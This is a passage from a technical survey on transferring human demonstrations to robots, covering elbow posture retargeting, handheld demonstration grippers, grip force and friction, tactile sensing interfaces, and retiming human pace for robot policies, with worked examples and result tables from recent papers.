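Contrary to what Manavalan and colleagues recommend, much current retargeting uses the spare joint to make the robot look more human. *HL-IK* (2025) describes a method that tracks the hand precisely and sets the elbow with a model trained on a large collection of retargeted human movements. *A Closed-Form Geometric Retargeting Solver for Upper Body Humanoid Robot Teleoperation* (2026) goes further and aligns the robot's upper arm and forearm with the person's instead of matching the hand. It argues that matching the hand is slow, often causes unwanted motion and can confine the robot to the space a human arm can reach.

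Human-like elbow positions are useful when a person is steering the robot. Tan and colleagues note that if the robot tracks only the wrist, its elbow can drift or jump between nearby hand positions, and the operator needs to know where the arm will be. The argument is weaker for a robot working alone, although people nearby might also find a familiar posture easier to anticipate.

Tan and colleagues place the human elbow direction in the null space, as a soft preference that has to give way to the wrist. They also weaken it as the person's arm straightens. On a straight arm the elbow lies almost on the line from shoulder to wrist, so its direction from that line is mostly measurement noise. They compared the options on a humanoid reaching forward to nearly full stretch:

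| Elbow guidance | Average difference from the human posture | Average joint acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7° | 2.8 rad/s² |
| Fixed target | 14.0° | 169.0 rad/s² |
| Fades as the arm straightens | 16.9° | 3.0 rad/s² |

Removing the last three degrees of difference from the human elbow posture multiplied the acceleration by more than 50. Looser imitation of the elbow did more than improve appearance, since it kept the arm farther from singular postures than no guidance did. A feature of human movement that comes from the human body can therefore be worth copying if it happens to suit the robot, but designers have to check this for each robot. The benefit also depends on the movement. In a fast circular motion that took the arms out of their normal range, the method did not make the posture more human-like than competing methods did.

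Human posture can still affect a robot's movement after posture matching is dropped as a goal. Chang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Wrist-Target Construction and Joint-Angle Limits*, retargeted 25 recordings of one person hammering, laying bricks, lifting, stacking and reaching across the body to a Unitree H1-2 humanoid. When the robot matched the directions of the person's upper arm and forearm, its reaching arm hit a joint limit at some point in 20 of the 25 recordings. When Chang removed posture matching and required only that the wrist reach a target, the reaching arm still hit a limit in 8 recordings and the other arm in 14.

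The target position for the robot's wrist still depended on how bent the person's elbow was. A common way to set that target is to point each segment of the robot's arm in the same direction as the matching segment of the person's arm. If the person's arm is nearly straight, the target is nearly at the robot's full stretch. Chang rescaled the distance from shoulder to wrist so that it never exceeded 88% of the robot's arm length, which cut the counts to 6 and 5. But rescaling moves the hands, including relative to each other. With 20 cm bars attached to the arms, none of the 10 rescaled movements that Chang checked kept the required 8 cm between the arms, compared with 5 of 10 when the robot matched arm directions. When two hands hold one brick, such a shift could matter more than a joint at its limit.

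Retargeting whole bodies can also introduce errors that come from neither the person nor the robot. General Motion Retargeting, a widely used method from *Retargeting Matters* (2025), lines up the resting poses of the two bodies, scales different parts of the body by different amounts and then searches in two stages for joint angles that fit. *From Video to Vision* (2026) uses it to turn videos of people carrying things into movements for a humanoid to learn from. Retargeting errors can put feet through the floor, push limbs through each other or make joints suddenly speed up. *Retargeting Matters* reports that such errors sometimes made a movement impossible for a robot to learn. *ReActor* (2026) avoids the first two problems by retargeting inside a physics simulation, where solid bodies cannot pass through each other. A learner that treats the converted movement as correct will try to reproduce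 any errors in it.

For a few tasks, posture is itself the goal. *RoboSTAR* (2026) describes a system that translates text into sign language on humanoid robots, where arm position and finger shape carry the meaning. The system still treats elbow posture as a soft term that helps to choose between possible arm configurations, and it omits any part of a movement that the robot has no joints for. Such an omission might change the word being signed, though it could be harmless when a robot opens a drawer.

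### Changing the demonstration

Researchers can have people demonstrate a task in a way that leaves less of the human movement to correct for the robot's body. The usual tool is a handheld gripper based on a 2024 design called the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI). A person picks things up with a copy of the robot's gripper that has a camera attached, and the system records the gripper's path and how far it is open. The person has to grasp with two jaws, as the robot will, so there are no separate finger movements to correct. The elbow's movement needs no correction either, because the system doesn't record it.

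A gripper path recorded from a person still reflects the reach and agility of the human arm. *HandUMI* (2026) shows how much the resulting problems depend on the robot. Three people folded towels while wearing grippers on their hands, and the researchers converted 641 recordings into movements for seven simulated two-armed robots. One robot, OpenArm, had a joint at its limit in 27.5% of the frames, while three others stayed at or below 0.1%. One of those three, the R1 Lite, never reached a limit but collided with itself in 16.4% of the recordings.

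Filtering out unsuitable recordings introduces its own bias. *HandUMI* dropped 79 recordings because they would have swung a base joint of the PiPER, its chosen robot, too far. The other six robots could have used most or all of them. A policy trained on the remaining 562 folded a towel in 12 of 20 attempts on real PiPER arms, but the data reflects the PiPER's workspace as well as human habits.

The devices also add recording artifacts. *YUBI* (2026) explains that pistol-grip designs hold the fingers away from the point where the jaws meet, which dulls the sense of touch and makes fine control difficult. Camera-based tracking can also drift during fast movements. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey, concludes that handheld data complements recordings from the robot itself but can't fully replace them, because the two still differ in viewpoint, joint limits, dynamics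 and contact.

Another approach is to warn people as they demonstrate. *FeasibleCap* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) mounts an iPhone on a handheld gripper. Sixty times a second, the phone calculates whether the target robot could reach the current position, move its joints fast enough and avoid hitting itself. As the person approaches or crosses a limit, the phone vibrates and a translucent robot arm on its screen turns yellow, then red.

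With the warnings, a real robot successfully replayed 16 of 20 demonstrations, compared with 10 of 20 without them. Most of the gain came from tossing a block into a bin, where successes rose from 2 to 6 out of 10. In the easier pick-and-place task, the share of frames that violated a limit fell from 83.1% to 14.1%. Many of the violations were evidently harmless, since 8 of the 10 demonstrations made without warnings still replayed successfully.

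The tosses that still failed did so at release, when the person flicked their wrist faster than the robot's joints could move, too briefly for the person to react. A toss requires speed at release, which people get from the wrist, but a robot may need to get it another way. A warning that the robot can't follow the flick doesn't show people how the robot would throw.

*RUMI* (Avdiu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) instead projects the robot into a headset. Five people with little experience recorded 50 demonstrations with the projection and 50 without. Joint-limit violations occurred in 3 recordings with the projection and 16 without, but the projection condition also helped people start from a consistent pose, so the result mixes the two effects. People moved more slowly with the projection, apparently to let the virtual robot catch up, so their slowness is an artifact of the recording method.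 The handheld device also introduced jitter, which Avdiu and colleagues blame for slipping when a trained robot tightened a screw cap.

For tasks that involve walking and looking around, Xu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *HoMMI*, added a phone on a cap to two handheld grippers. Their robot's neck has only two joints and cannot copy every human head movement, so they recorded the point the person was looking at and let the robot turn its own head towards it. This preserves the purpose of the head movement without copying the neck's motion. It also helped demonstrations from people 167 cm and 182 cm tall transfer to the same robot.

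The robot delivered a box to a trolley in 85% of trials. A version that copied the full head pose and used ordinary head-camera images succeeded in 45%, and consistently failed to turn towards a trolley that started out of view. The two versions differed in their images as well as their head movement, but Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to turn to head movements the robot could not make. Success fell to 55% when the neck was held still, which suggests that looking around helped.

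Recording a person who is walking creates artifacts that recording at a tabletop does not. *Mobile UMI* (2026) notes that every step shifts the recorded position of the hand, so a robot trained on the recording can learn walking as if it were reaching. It therefore measures the hand's position relative to the chest. *HoMMI* measures everything relative to the left gripper.

The *HoMMI* recordings do not include elbow or torso positions, so the robot's controller has to set the posture itself. Xu and colleagues designed the controller to favour a preset "human" posture, and they show that the robot moves badly without this preference. Some default posture is evidently necessary, but the experiment does not test whether it has to be a human one.

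## Grip and force

Two films of a person lifting a plastic cup can show the same posture and path even if the person squeezes twice as hard in one of them. A robot that learns from film therefore has to get its grip force from another source. If it copies the force measured from a person's grip, it may drop the cup.

### How people set their grip

A cup held between the thumb and index finger stays up only because of friction. Gravity pulls on it with a force of mg, its mass times 9.81 m/s², and each finger carries half. A finger pressing with force F can support at most μF, where μ is the coefficient of friction between the finger and the cup. Each finger therefore has to press with at least

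F = mg / (2μ).

With less force the cup slips, and with too much it buckles.

Johansson and Westling (1984), in *Roles of glabrous skin receptors and sensorimotor memory in automatic control*, measured how hard people grip an object when they lift it. Nine people used a thumb and finger to lift a small object, usually weighing 400 g, by sides covered with sandpaper, suede or silk, in light too dim to tell the materials apart by eye. They also slowly opened their fingers until the object fell, which showed the weakest grip that would hold it. On each material, they gripped only somewhat harder than this minimum, so they squeezed silk much harder than sandpaper. When they washed their hands, which changed the friction but not the texture, their grip changed with the friction.

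These adjustments depend on touch. People began adjusting their grip to a new material about 0.1 seconds after contact. They also tightened it within 0.06 to 0.08 seconds after small slips, which they rarely noticed. When the researchers numbed the fingers of three people, the adaptation disappeared. The silk-covered object usually slipped, so they deliberately gripped harder and kept the harder grip on the other materials.

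Estimates of the usual safety margin vary. *Control of Precision Grip Force in Lifting and Holding of Low-Mass Objects* puts it at 20–50% of the force healthy adults use, which is 25–100% above the minimum. *Efficient tactile encoding of object slippage* gives only 10–20% above the minimum. In *Open-Source Instrumented Object to Study Dexterous Object Manipulation*, people who repeatedly moved an object back and forth exceeded the minimum by 4.61 N on average. Their grip loosened over time, through either practice or fatigue.

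Willemet, Roël and colleagues (2024), in *Grip force control under sudden change of friction*, had 20 people lift an object with glass sides that imperceptible vibrations could make more slippery. Eight of them didn't adapt their grip to the friction while lifting, but gripped harder, at 3.4 N compared with 2.6 N for those who adapted, which was enough in either condition. When the glass became more slippery while people were holding it, they tightened their grip, but they didn't loosen it when the glass became less slippery. A recorded grip may therefore be a response to friction that has since changed, or a habit.

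### Why the number does not carry over

Suppose a person holds a 100 g cup between two fingers and the coefficient of friction μ is 0.8. Each finger must press with at least 0.61 N to keep the cup from slipping, and with a 30% margin the person uses 0.80 N. The table shows what happens if a two-fingered robot copies this force. The friction values are only illustrative.

| What touches the cup | μ | Minimum per finger | Result of pressing with 0.80 N |
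|---|---|---|---|
| Human fingertips | 0.8 | 0.61 N | Holds, with a 30% margin |
| Smooth plastic pads | 0.4 | 1.23 N | Drops the cup |
| Soft rubber pads | 1.2 | 0.41 N | Holds, with nearly twice the force needed |

The margin also depends on the body. According to Neuroscience News, Alkis Hadjiosif and Maurice Smith found that people set it mainly by how uncertain they are about the object's weight and other physical properties, whereas earlier researchers had assumed it was a fixed fraction of the minimum. A robot that has weighed the cup may need a smaller margin. Some of the margin compensates for unsteady movement. *Increase in Grasp Force Reflects a Desire to Improve Movement Precision* (Takagi, Kambara and Koike, 2019) reports that people reaching for a target tightened their grip at the points where their hand strayed most, and did so in advance. Reaction time also matters because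 a cup in free fall drops about 2.4 cm in 0.07 seconds. A robot that corrects slips faster than a person does can hold the cup more loosely, while a slower one needs a larger margin.

To treat the cup as gently as the person does, the robot with plastic pads has to grip it harder and lift it more slowly. If the cup buckles at 1.5 N per finger, the robot has to stay between 1.23 and 1.5 N. It can't have the person's 30% margin, because that would take 1.59 N. An upward acceleration *a* raises the minimum force to m(g + a)/(2μ), so the robot can accelerate at no more than about 2.2 m/s² before the cup slips or buckles. The person could reach about 14 m/s² within the same limit.

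The upper limit on grip force can depend on the area of contact. The fruit-picking robot in *Learning-Based Slip Detection for Robotic Fruit Grasping and Manipulation under Leaf Interference* tightens a finger when its sensors detect a slip, but its designers tuned the motors to keep the pressure on an apple below 0.31 megapascals, the most that the flesh and skin can take without lasting damage. That pressure amounts to 31 N over a square centimetre, but only about 6 N over a fifth of that area. A robot with broad, soft pads can therefore press harder than one with narrow, hard ones.

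For soft foods, the limit may depend on how much the food changes shape. *Modeling of a Soft-Rigid Gripper Actuated by a Linear-Extension Soft Pneumatic Actuator* describes a gripper with a force limit of 2 N for light bulbs and raw eggs and a movement limit of 3 mm for bread and cake. These limits are based on the least force or movement that let the gripper lift each object securely. The distinction between brittle and soft objects should apply to any robot, but the 2 N and 3 mm limits apply only to that gripper.

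The limit on how much force the object can take should carry over, along with the person's wish not to damage it. That wish can require a gentler grip than the object's limit does, since someone may object to dents in a cake long before it falls apart. But the person's grip force reveals little about either. People hold even sturdy objects with a force fairly close to the point where they would slip, so a light grip doesn't show that the object is fragile. If a person holds a cup at 0.80 N without damaging it, the robot learns that 0.80 N is safe. But the robot needs 1.23 N to hold the cup, and the recording doesn't show whether the cup can withstand that.

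### What the camera misses

*GIFT* (Sarusi, 2026) tested how much measuring force affects a robot's grip. In a recording made without a robot, a person wearing a glove grasped and held a plastic cup while a head-mounted camera filmed. Strips along the glove measured how far the fingers bent, and fingertip sensors, calibrated in newtons against a scale, measured force.

The robot hand that later did the task had no touch sensors, so Sarusi estimated force from the current its motors drew, which rises when the fingers push against something. Sarusi first recorded the current at different finger positions with the hand empty. While the robot held the cup, software subtracted this baseline from the measured current and converted the remainder into newtons.

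Sarusi trained two policies on the same recordings, one with the fingertip forces and one with zeros in their place. Both held the cup in all 25 of their trials, but the median grip was 1.20 N with force inputs and 2.55 N without them.

The policy outputs finger positions, and its training never directly rewarded a light grip. Sarusi's explanation is that force inputs change which demonstrated finger positions the policy reproduces. Without them, the policy has no indication that the grip is already firm enough.

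A third policy, which received only camera images, failed to grasp the cup in all 15 trials. It lacked both force measurements and information about the hand's position. The policy that had images and hand position but no force measurements never failed, so the third policy's failures don't show that grasping requires force measurements. The difference between 1.20 N and 2.55 N is better evidence of what film leaves out.

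The test covered one kind of cup in one place, with the arm following a fixed path. A single operator recorded the outcomes and knew which policy was running. Each policy came from a single training run, so the 25 trials don't show how much the grip would vary if Sarusi retrained the policies.

The experiment also does not show that the robot matched the person's grip, because the glove and the motors measure force differently and Sarusi therefore did not compare the two. Even the robot's lighter grip may have been much firmer than necessary. If the empty cup weighed 10 g and the coefficient of friction was 0.4, each finger needed to press with only about 0.12 N, a tenth of the force the robot used.

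### Three ways to pass on force

*GIFT* uses different instruments for the person and the robot but relies on both measuring force in newtons. Other researchers give the person and the robot the same sensor, or train software to translate between two sensors.

Adeniji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Feel the Force*, put the same type of magnetic touch sensor on a person's thumb and on one jaw of a robot gripper. They represented the person's hand by only its thumb and index finger, to match the gripper's two jaws. Their policy predicts the force that the person would apply at each moment, as well as the movement. A controller then changes the gripper's opening by k(F̂ − F), where F̂ is the predicted force, F is the measured force and k is a small constant. It repeats this until the two forces nearly match.

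The robot learned each of five tasks from 30 demonstrations and succeeded in 58 of 75 trials. It succeeded in 13 of 15 trials each with soft bread, an egg and a bottle cap, 10 of 15 with a bag of chips, and 9 of 15 when taking a single cup from a stack. Crushing the food counted as failure, so these scores reflect gentleness.

Two comparison policies received the glove's force readings but did not predict a target force. One, which could only open or close the gripper fully, twisted off the bottle cap in 11 of 15 trials but failed every trial of the other four tasks. The other copied the distance between the person's thumb and finger and failed all 75 trials. In a simpler test of lifting bread, the main policy succeeded in 10 of 10 trials both with and without force readings. For this gripper, having a target force was evidently more important than having force as an input. In *GIFT*, force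 was only an input and still made a large difference, but that robot had a different hand and could adjust each finger.

Adeniji and colleagues also trained their method on teleoperated demonstrations. It then succeeded in only 21 of 75 trials, and they found the force signals less reliable than those from the glove. An operator who can't feel the object has to judge the grip by eye, so some of the recorded force is probably an artifact of teleoperation.

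Their controller aims for the force a person would use, even though the cup example shows the risk of doing so. It probably works because the sensor's surface touches the object on both the thumb and the gripper, which makes the friction more similar. With a different surface on the gripper, the same target force could be too low.

In *OSMO* (Yin, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a person and a human-like robot hand wore the same glove, which has 12 sensors on the fingertips and palm that measure sideways forces as well as pressure. The robot learned from 140 human demonstrations to wipe marker off a whiteboard. Over 12 trials, it erased an average of 72% of the marker, a figure reported as a success rate. A version with camera images and joint positions but no touch erased 56%, and one with joint positions alone erased 27%.

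Chance could explain the gap between 72% and 56%, because the standard deviation between trials was nearly 30 percentage points. The types of failure are more convincing evidence that touch helps. Robots without touch often pressed too lightly or lost hold of the sponge, and touch eliminated these failures. All the versions sometimes left part of the marker unwiped, probably because position errors accumulated.

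More of a person's force should carry over to a robot in wiping ink off a board than in holding a cup. The pressure needed to remove the ink depends on the sponge, the ink and the board, which stay the same when a robot takes over. The force needed to grip the sponge depends on the fingers, as with the cup.

A shared glove works only if the robot's hand fits into it. In *TactAlign*, Wi, Yin and colleagues (2026) instead trained software to translate between different sensors. Their demonstrators wore the *OSMO* glove, which has one sensing point on each fingertip, while the robot's fingertips had 30 each. The software pairs moments from human and robot recordings of the same task when the fingertips and the object were in similar positions and moving in similar ways. It discards pairs in which only the human or only the robot was touching something, then learns to convert glove signals into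 robot signals.

Across three tasks (pivoting a box, plugging in an adapter and closing a lid), the robot succeeded 79% of the time with translated touch, 28% with untranslated touch and 21% with no touch. On the adapter task, it succeeded less often with untranslated touch (12%) than with none (42%). With translated touch, it also learned to screw in a light bulb from human demonstrations alone and succeeded in all 10 trials, while the versions without touch or without translation never succeeded.

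The same movement can involve different forces, so matching movements doesn't guarantee that the translation preserves force. To test whether it did, Wi and colleagues trained a force estimator on the robot's sensors and gave it translated glove signals. Translation removed 93% to 99% of the error, depending on the direction of the force. In one direction, though, the error was still 0.7 N larger than with the robot's own signals. That difference is more than the 0.61 N needed to hold the cup in the example.

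Other translation methods match human and robot hands in different ways. *UniTacHand* (2025) describes training on paired human and robot recordings, which Wi and colleagues consider hard to collect when objects slide or move. *TacOT* (2026) uses both human and robot demonstrations and matches moments by touch as well as action.

| Interface | Example | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
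| Shared sensor | Adeniji and colleagues; *OSMO* | The same sensor on the person and the robot | Restricts the choice of robot hand |
| Learned alignment | Wi and colleagues | Human and robot recordings of the same task | Translation can blur small differences in force |
| Shared physical unit | Sarusi | Calibration in newtons on both sides | The two instruments may disagree |

None of these interfaces solves the friction problem by itself, because a robot can reproduce the person's force exactly and still drop the cup. The robot needs to find the minimum force for its own grip, for instance by detecting slips as the fruit picker does, and to learn the maximum from the object or from someone who knows the object.

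Gloves may also change the grip they record. *High-resolution imaging of skin deformation* notes that people who lose their sense of touch grip excessively hard and still drop things often. A thick glove could also make people grip harder, though it dulls touch much less than an anaesthetic does. Gloves also replace the skin's friction with their own. Comparing gloved and bare-handed grips on an object with built-in force sensors would show how large these effects are.

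### Choosing a grasp

People also choose where to hold an object and with which fingers. *Assessment of Hand Function Through the Coordination of Contact Forces* gives the examples of holding a champagne glass with the fingertips, a hammer with the whole hand, and a large, heavy object with both hands. People often use both hands only because of their size and strength. A large robot may need only one arm for a box that a person carries with two, and a small robot may need both arms for something a person lifts with one hand.

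The way a person grips a hammer depends on both the hand and the task. People wrap four fingers and a thumb around the handle to stop it from twisting, but a gripper with wide jaws could clamp it instead. They hold the handle near its end because a longer swing makes the head move faster, which also helps a robot drive nails. The same person might hold the hammer near the head when passing it to someone, to leave the handle free. Since the hand and the hammer haven't changed, the difference must come from what the person is about to do. Recording an object in several uses can therefore help to separate the parts of a grip that serve the task from those that depend on the demonstrator's anatomy.

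Holding a champagne glass by the stem keeps a warm hand from heating the wine, avoids squeezing the thin bowl, and keeps fingers off the rim that someone will drink from. Heating the wine is no concern for a gripper with cool pads. A robot still has to avoid squeezing the bowl or touching the rim, though it could do so with a different arrangement of fingers.

Recording where the hand touches the object is one way to preserve such choices. *TouchBridge* (2026) describes a retargeting method that matches the contact patches measured by touch sensors instead of the hand's pose. Robots trained on the converted demonstrations succeeded substantially more often than those trained by copying hand poses. Matching contact patches can keep a robot's fingers on the stem of the glass, but the patches also reflect the number and spacing of human fingers. A two-jaw gripper can't touch five places at once,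 and the gripper in *ART* did poorly when it copied human contact points directly.

For a robot hand very different from a human one, it may be more useful to record which parts of the object the person left free. Any hand should avoid a knife's blade, a jug's spout and a cup's rim. Leaving a part free can also show consideration for the next person, as when someone passes scissors handles first. But a single recording can't show whether the person left a part free on purpose or just didn't need to touch it.

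A human grasp is sometimes worse for the person receiving an object than the grasp a robot could use. Someone carrying a hot mug usually holds it by the handle, then has to put it down or turn it awkwardly so that the other person can take the handle. A robot with heat-resistant pads can hold the mug by its body and offer the handle. If it copies the human grasp, it covers the only part the other person can hold comfortably.

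## Pace

Unlike grip force, pace is easy to measure in a video. The large RH20T dataset pairs recordings of people with recordings of robots doing the same tasks. In *Frame-Level Temporal Alignment for Human-to-Robot Visual Adaptation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 63,830 of these pairs. The robot took a median of 2.12 times as long as the person and was slower in 90.1% of pairs. The typical robot was slower in all 145 tasks.

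How much slower a teleoperated arm is than a person depends on the task. In *Traj2Action*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) timed people and a teleoperated arm on four tasks. People averaged 5.09 seconds per demonstration and the arm 17.98. The arm took 2.52 times as long as a person to put a tomato in a tray and 3.85 times as long to stack paper cups.

Comparing the lengths of a human video and a robot video can be misleading. In RH20T, an average of 31.7% of a human video passes before the action begins, compared with 2.6% of a robot video. That wait is unrelated to how fast the person works, so anyone learning a pace from the video has to remove it first.

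### Why robots are slower

According to Fitts's law, a long-established result in psychology, the time a person takes to reach a target grows with log₂(2D/W), where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. Halving the width therefore adds a fixed amount of time, which depends partly on the body. People slow down near small targets because their muscles are imprecise and they need a moment to correct a movement by eye. A robot with more precise joints may not need to slow down as much, while one with a slow camera may need to slow down more.

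Robots also react late. In *Realtime-VLA V2*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the delays in a lightweight arm with an ordinary camera. Each image reached the computer about 88 milliseconds after the camera took it, and the arm lagged behind its commands by another 150 milliseconds. In some parts of a task, the hardware limits the arm's speed. In others, the arm could move faster but would fail because its information is out of date.

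A robot that copies a human pace can exceed its own limits. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, trained a robot on recordings of people folding a towel with a handheld gripper, at the people's original pace. With a standard controller, the robot folded the towel in 4 of 30 attempts. The same policy succeeded in 29 of 30 with a controller that smoothed the path and slowed the arm wherever it reached a limit on speed, acceleration or torque.

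Teleoperation itself adds delay. According to Yang and colleagues, operators struggle to record fast demonstrations because the hardware limits them and they see the results of their commands late. Moon and colleagues compared teleoperated recordings with those of people moving a handheld gripper directly. Two to four centimetres from a grasp or release, teleoperators moved at 45% of their open-space speed, while people with handheld grippers moved at 67% of their own open-space speed. On the same teleoperated paths, a model of handheld pace predicted speeds 1.57 times the teleoperators' near a grasp and 1.28 times theirs in open space.

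A robot arm's top speed should matter most in open space, where the arm moves fastest. The extra slowness near grasps is therefore probably an artifact of the recording, caused by the operator hesitating. The robot recordings in RH20T were also made by teleoperation, so the ratio of 2.12 reflects both the robots' limits and the difficulty of steering them.

### Stretching a pour

Suppose that a person reaches out with a jug for 0.5 seconds, pours for 3 seconds and returns in 0.5 seconds. A robot could stretch the whole movement by 2.12, or only the parts that the arm limits:

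| Phase | Person | Everything stretched | Only reach and return stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.5 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| Pour | 3.0 s | 6.4 s | 3.0 s |
| Return | 0.5 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| Total | 4.0 s | 8.5 s | 5.1 s |

The duration of the pour depended on the liquid rather than the arm. To make it last 6.4 seconds, the robot would have to tilt the jug less, and the thinner stream might run down the outside. Keeping the phases in proportion would stretch the pour along with everything else. The pour takes up 75% of the person's time, but it should take up only 59% of the robot's.

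### What could carry over

The simplest approach is to copy the person's absolute speed. This makes sense when something outside the robot sets the pace, such as the liquid or a conveyor belt. In one task in *AdaTempo* (Cao, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a robot had to grasp objects from a fast belt. A policy trained on the original teleoperated demonstrations succeeded in 2 of 30 trials, and one trained on accelerated demonstrations succeeded in 29. But for the reach and return, the person's speed may be too fast for the robot, or much slower than it can manage.

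Another approach is to assume a fixed ratio between human and robot speed. Zhou and colleagues trained part of their policy on the paths of both human hands and robot grippers. They sampled the human path 30 times a second and the robot path 10 times a second, so that successive points would be about the same distance apart in both. This 3:1 combination worked best of those they tried, with 76% success on the tomato task, compared with 60% for the same design without human data. The ratio helps the robot learn from human paths, but it doesn't transfer the person's pace, because the robot's actions still come from teleoperated recordings.

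*Relative tempo* means which phases of a task are faster or slower than the others, regardless of the total duration. Cao, Niu and colleagues cite evidence that people roughly preserve it in skilled movements when they speed up or slow down. Their method extracts relative tempo from teleoperated demonstrations in four steps:

1. Match up corresponding moments in the demonstrations, using the arm's movement and the state of the gripper.
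2. Divide the task into 160 segments and rank them within each demonstration, from 0 for the slowest to 1 for the fastest.
3. Take the median rank *m* of each segment across demonstrations, and calculate a confidence *q* that falls from 1 towards 0 as the demonstrations disagree.
4. Speed up each segment by c_min + (c_max − c_min) × m × q.

For a pouring task, the researchers set c_min to 1.6 and c_max to 3.8. If all the demonstrations agree on a fast segment with m = 0.9, the robot does it about 3.6 times as fast as recorded (1.6 + 2.2 × 0.9). A slow segment with m = 0.1 becomes about 1.8 times as fast. If the demonstrations disagree about the fast segment, so that q = 0.5, the robot does it only about 2.6 times as fast. The method then smooths these values and trains an ordinary policy on the accelerated demonstrations.

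With the method, the robot's average time on the pouring task fell from 32.2 to 18.3 seconds, while its success rate stayed at 26 of 30 trials. Across six real tasks, success rose from 58.3% to 77.8%. Most of that gain came from the conveyor belt task, and across the other five, success rose from 69% to 74%. The upper and lower bounds on speed came from trial runs for each task, so relative tempo determined which parts of a task sped up most, but not how fast the robot moved overall.

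Three people who each recorded the conveyor task 20 times agreed closely on relative tempo, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 between their tempo profiles. But all three were teleoperating, and Cao, Niu and colleagues acknowledge that shared teleoperation habits may affect the result. Teleoperators slow down much more near a grasp than people using handheld grippers do, which suggests that these habits do affect it. The agreement between operators therefore doesn't show that the task requires their tempo.

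Recordings of people using their own hands avoid this problem. *EgoSpeedUp* (Oh, Domae and Yagi, 2026) divided 80 teleoperated demonstrations and 40 human ones into the same four phases, such as approach, grasp, place and release. For each phase, it divided the number of frames in the robot recording by the number in each human recording. The average of these ratios became the robot's speed-up for that phase, except that the method never slowed the robot down.

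One task was to pull a rope straight, which people did with a quick swing. The other was to move a base block with two more blocks stacked on it. The method sped up the early phases of the rope task by factors of about 3.6 to 6, but the block task by only 1.2 to 2.1.

| Training data | Rope: successes | Rope: average time | Block: successes | Block: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original timing | 12 of 20 | 14.8 s | 11 of 20 | 14.5 s |
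| Everything four times as fast | 11 of 20 | 5.9 s | 5 of 20 | 4.9 s |
| Tempo from human recordings | 16 of 20 | 5.6 s | 17 of 20 | 12.9 s |

Calculating one speed-up for the whole task instead of one per phase lowered the success rate by 17.5 percentage points. Using 5 human recordings instead of 40 lowered it by 22.5 points.

The human swing is an efficient way to straighten the rope, but the task doesn't require it. At the original slow timing, all eight failures happened while the robot was grasping the rope rather than straightening it.

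The robot's target pace was also slower than the person's. The human recordings had about 20 frames a second and the robot recordings about 10, so matching the number of frames makes the robot take twice as long as the person. If an operator takes 5 seconds over a pour that takes a person 3, the recordings have 50 and 60 frames. The ratio of robot frames to human frames is below 1, so the method leaves the pour at 5 seconds. With equal frame rates, the ratio would be 1.67 and the pour would last 3 seconds, matching the person's. Oh and colleagues acknowledge this constant scaling. Half of human speed may suit the arm, but that figure comes from the frame rates of the recordings, not from a comparison of the two bodies.

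The methods so far need several demonstrations of each task. Moon and colleagues instead trained a single *speed prior*, a model that predicts how fast people move along a given path, on many tasks at once. It takes in 32 centimetres of path at a time, images from a wrist camera and the task instruction, and predicts a range of likely speeds for every 2 centimetres. The training data includes both teleoperated and handheld demonstrations, each labelled by type, so the model can predict how fast someone with a handheld gripper would follow a teleoperated path. The researchers keep the teleoperated path, replace its timing with the median prediction and train the robot's policy on the result.

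If the two grippers differ, the model changes only the arm's speed, because a gripper's mechanism determines how fast it closes. Few methods explicitly separate the body's effect on pace from the demonstrator's, as this one does.

On 120 simulated tasks, policies trained this way succeeded an average of 4.9 percentage points more often than a policy with the original timing that the researchers sped up uniformly to match. At about 2.4 times the original speed, they moved with 52% less jerk (abrupt change in acceleration). For a cup-stacking task on a real robot, all the recordings came from a handheld gripper, and the researchers used the shortest quarter of them as the model for pace. The robot's average time fell from 6.02 to 3.50 seconds, and it succeeded in 29 of 30 trials at both speeds. A policy trained only on the shortest quarter succeeded in 9 of 30, so the slower recordings were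 useful for learning the movements.

This method could have trouble with the jug. It cuts out the moments when the gripper is still, which removes an operator's hesitation. But a person may also hold a tilted jug still while it empties, and the model can make up for that lost wait only by slowing the movement just before or after it. The real-robot tasks, which included stacking cups, folding a towel and clearing up rubbish, did not test this.

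### Pace as something to optimise

Other researchers don't look for a pace to copy. They make the robot as fast as it can be without failing.

*SAIL* (Arachchige, Chen et al., 2025) gives the robot a fast setting and a slow one. The robot uses the slow one when the gripper is about to open or close, or when the movement resembles the more intricate parts of the demonstrations. It never moves so fast that it finishes its planned actions before the next plan is ready. In simulation, it lifted an object about four times as fast as in the demonstrations, but did a task that required precise alignment only 1.18 times as fast.

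On six of seven real tasks, the system did better than a uniformly sped-up ordinary policy by a measure that combines speed and success. When packing chicken, it succeeded in 9 of 10 trials, compared with 4 for the ordinary policy. Its largest speed-up on a real task, 3.26 times, was in wiping a board, but there it succeeded in only 7 of 10 trials, compared with 9 for the ordinary policy. Arachchige and colleagues suspect that its controller could not adjust to continuous contact at that speed. High speed also changes how objects behave, and in simulation the robot sometimes threw a can out of the workspace.

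Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpeed*, let the policy choose its speed during training. At each moment, the method creates versions of the upcoming movement at speeds from 0.8 to 2.2 times the original, and trains the policy on the version with the lowest

cost = prediction error / (w + log h).

Here *h* is how much of the demonstration the plan covers, and *w* is a constant that the designer chooses. Suppose *w* = 0 and a plan covers 20 steps at the original speed. At double speed it covers 40, and log 40 is 23% greater than log 20, so the policy learns the faster version if the prediction error at that speed is less than 23% higher. If *w* = 1, the limit is 17%, so a larger *w* makes the robot slower. The researchers describe *w* as a way to control "motion style", but demonstrators and users have no say in its value.

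The table compares four of these methods with policies trained on the original timing, on real robots.

| Method | Tasks | Success, original timing | Success, new timing | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative tempo (Cao, Niu and colleagues) | 6 | 58% | 78% | 2.02 |
| Tempo from human recordings (Oh and colleagues) | 2 | 58% | 83% | 1.58 |
| Speed prior (Moon and colleagues) | Cup stacking | 97% | 97% | 1.72 |
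| Lowest-cost speed (Hu and colleagues) | 4 | 62% | 67% | 1.78 |

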